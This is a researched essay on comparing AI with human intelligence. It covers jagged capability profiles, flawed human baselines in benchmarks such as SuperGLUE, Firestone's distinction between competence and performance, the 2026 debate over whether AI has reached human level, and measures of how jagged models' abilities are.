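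Machines can reach human level at different tasks decades apart. Calculators have long outdone everyone at arithmetic, but the best model in Stanford HAI's 2026 report still read clocks far less reliably than people. Even for one game, the date depends on which people the machine is compared with. A program won a tournament game against an amateur chess player in 1967, but none beat the world champion in a match until 1997.

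The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose argument Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on, argues that there may never be a period when AI is roughly like us, because today's chatbots are already so far ahead in some ways that developers would have to "dumb them down" to match a normal person. Someone waiting for a humanlike stage as a warning of superhuman AI could therefore get no warning.

### People judged by a test of machine strengths

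Suppose an examiner who knew only computers wrote a 100-item test of general ability, with 30 items on multiplying two ten-digit numbers, 30 on the dates of minor treaties, 20 on translating between randomly chosen languages, and 20 on reading the time from a clock. A typical adult without paper or reference books would solve perhaps 18 of the clock items and one or two of the rest. The examiner would report that people perform at about 20% of machine level, fail at elementary multiplication, and are unusually good at reading clocks.

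Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a similar point with animals. A dolphin could fault humans for being unable to communicate by echolocation, since every solver looks narrow when judged on tasks that someone else chose. The two also ask why apes aren't the standard for general intelligence.

A list of human tasks isn't arbitrary when the question is about people. Anyone who wants to know whether a machine can do a nurse's job should test it on what nurses do. But this doesn't make the list a measure of intelligence in general. Monperrus thinks that "human-competitive" is now a minimum for most digital tasks, and prefers to ask instead on which tasks people still match the best AI.

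### Unfair comparisons

Even with an agreed list of tasks, the human score may be wrong. Declerck and colleagues examined claims that language systems were superhuman and found that the best systems beat people on six of the ten tasks in *SuperGLUE*. But on BoolQ, a task made up of yes-or-no questions, the testers had measured people on only 100 questions, about 3% of the test. The human score of 89.0% therefore has a margin of error of about six points, and the best system's 92.4% falls within it.

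On ReCoRD, a reading test where systems scored well above people, the workers who set the human score earned about $3.60 an hour, which may not have encouraged them to be careful. Some official answers were also wrong. One passage described shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, yet the official answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with it was "true". A careful reader would be marked wrong on that question, while a system trained on similar questions may have learned a pattern that leads to the official answer.

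Most of these faults make people look worse than they are, but one makes them look better. On eight of the ten tasks, the human score comes from a majority vote of four or five workers. If five workers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. The human score is therefore that of a small group, not of the median or best person.

The psychologist Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that testers can also underrate machines. He separates competence, meaning what a solver knows, from performance, meaning what it does in a particular test. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface. Their clumsy hands had hidden what they knew. He describes three ways to make comparisons fairer:

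- Give machines human limits. When researchers altered images to fool vision programs that saw through a model of the human eye, the altered images also fooled people who saw them briefly.
- Give people machine limits. An image classifier has to pick a label from a fixed list even for meaningless noise. People who had to choose from such a list agreed with the machine's odd choices more often than chance would predict.
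- Adapt the task to each solver, as in the repeat of Ullman's photograph-cropping experiment.

A difference that remains after such changes is more likely to be real. Firestone's example is judging whether two shapes are the same, which people find trivial. Nine image classifiers of the time did little better than chance at it, and neither eyesight nor a restricted choice of answers could explain the gap.

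*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the same distinction to language models. By this standard, GPT-5.4's errors in counting letters came largely from the format, as did the gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3. Models' failure to count long rows of symbols seems to reflect a deeper limitation. But a user who asks a question in a format that makes the model fail still gets a wrong answer, so Firestone's argument matters for claims about what a model can do in principle, and much less for deciding whether to rely on it in a given product.

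*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of a related bias, "anthropofabulation", or scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. The car wash question is a mild example. Many people took the answer "walk" as proof that chatbots lack common sense, although nearly three in ten of the people Opper polled gave the same answer.

### The dispute of 2026

In February 2026 four researchers at the University of California San Diego argued in the journal Nature that AI has already reached human level. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, start from a common definition of general intelligence. According to the summary by Johnson for their university and the extracts in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, their argument runs roughly as follows:

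1. A system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do.
2. No person is perfect or masters every field, so a machine doesn't have to either.
3. We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and should judge machines in the same way.
4. Leading language models pass as human in conversation, win gold medals at olympiads and solve PhD-level problems in several fields.
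5. So they have general intelligence, at least if individual people do.

Their standard is stricter than the most-tasks claim, because it requires "almost all" rather than "most". The evidence in step 4 covers many fields, but it consists largely of tasks that people find hard. Success on such tasks is good evidence that a person can do easier ones, but not that a model can, so step 5 doesn't follow until someone also tests the model on a sample of ordinary tasks. Chen and colleagues could reply that people fail at plenty of ordinary tasks too, and that nobody tests a stranger on them before calling that person intelligent.

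The list of tasks is also a weak point. In the comments on Daily Nous, the philosopher Daniel Story notes that the definition refers to what humans can do, yet Chen and colleagues call requiring a body anthropocentric bias. They point to Stephen Hawking, who did physics while communicating almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. His example shows that intelligence doesn't require movement. But many everyday tasks, such as finding one's way round a strange kitchen, do require a body, and leaving them off the list excludes some of the tasks machines do worst.

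Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, object that good scores on known tests don't show flexibility in new situations, which they take to be the original meaning of artificial general intelligence (AGI). They cite an experiment in which models and people often gave news sources the same reliability rating, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident ratings. This is useful evidence that similar ratings can occur despite a difference that would matter elsewhere. Their claim about new situations is less convincing now, because they wrote before GPT-6 Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3.

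Despite those results, Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, disputed that Astra is AGI, according to a September 2026 report in the Spanish newspaper Expansión. ARC Prize said when it published the scores that it was not claiming Astra is AGI. That caution is reasonable under any of the four definitions, because one set of games is a single kind of task.

Other critics deny that behaviour could settle the question. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that we know language models work by statistically predicting the next token, and that this explains their behaviour without any need for intelligence. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects on Daily Nous that a large enough lookup table could give all the right answers while understanding nothing. Maudlin's example shows that behaviour doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. Vannacci's argument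 seems flawed, since by the same reasoning a complete account of how neurons work would show that people aren't intelligent either. Neither argument affects the four claims defined above, which concern only how well a model performs.

Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026) argue in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* that human intelligence is social and collective, so a single person is the wrong thing to compare with AI. Comparing AI with groups instead would set a much higher bar, because a hospital or a university can do far more than its best member.

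### Measuring how jagged a profile is

A jagged profile combines abilities far above human level on some tasks with abilities far below it on others. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Marcus is a co-author. The paper divides ability into ten equally weighted domains taken from a theory of human intelligence and rates two models.

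| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80% | 90% |
| Reading and writing | 60% | 100% |
| Mathematics | 40% | 100% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 70% |
| Working memory | 20% | 40% |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 40% | 40% |
| Vision | 0% | 40% |
| Hearing and speech | 0% | 60% |
| Speed | 30% | 30% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

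A model gets no extra credit for exceeding the well-educated adult, so strength in mathematics can't make up for weakness in memory, and only a model that passes in every domain scores 100%. In that respect the scale is a version of the every-task claim. But scores below 100% depend on how the domains are weighted. GPT-5 would score 65% if the three memory domains counted as one, and 97% on the first three domains alone.

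Whether GPT-5 is more jagged than GPT-4 depends on the measure. The standard deviation across the ten domains rose from 27 to 31 points, but it fell by almost half relative to the average score, and the number of domains at zero fell from four to one. Scores are also capped at 100%, so they don't measure superhuman ability. A model could score 100% in every domain, and so look perfectly even, while being slightly better than people at vision and a thousand times better at arithmetic.

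Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, measured unevenness without that ceiling. They asked 30 versions of language models 155 open-ended scientific questions, such as how to detect a new force of nature, and counted how many distinct and coherent ideas each produced before running out. Stronger models had more ideas on average, but their counts also varied more from question to question. Models' results on general and scientific questions correlated at 0.76, so models that did well on one kind didn't always do well on the other.

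The wider range in stronger models may partly result from counting ideas. A model that averages three ideas per question can't fall far below its average, while one that averages thirty can vary widely in both directions. The study had no human participants, so it can't show whether scientists perform more evenly. It tested only models from 2025 or earlier.

None of these studies shows whether profiles became more even in 2026. The evidence on single weaknesses is mixed, since models improved quickly on ARC-AGI-3 and at reading clocks but much less at counting long rows. Answering the question would require testing the models of 2025 and 2026 and the same group of people on one broad set of tasks, chosen before anyone knew which ones the newer models failed.
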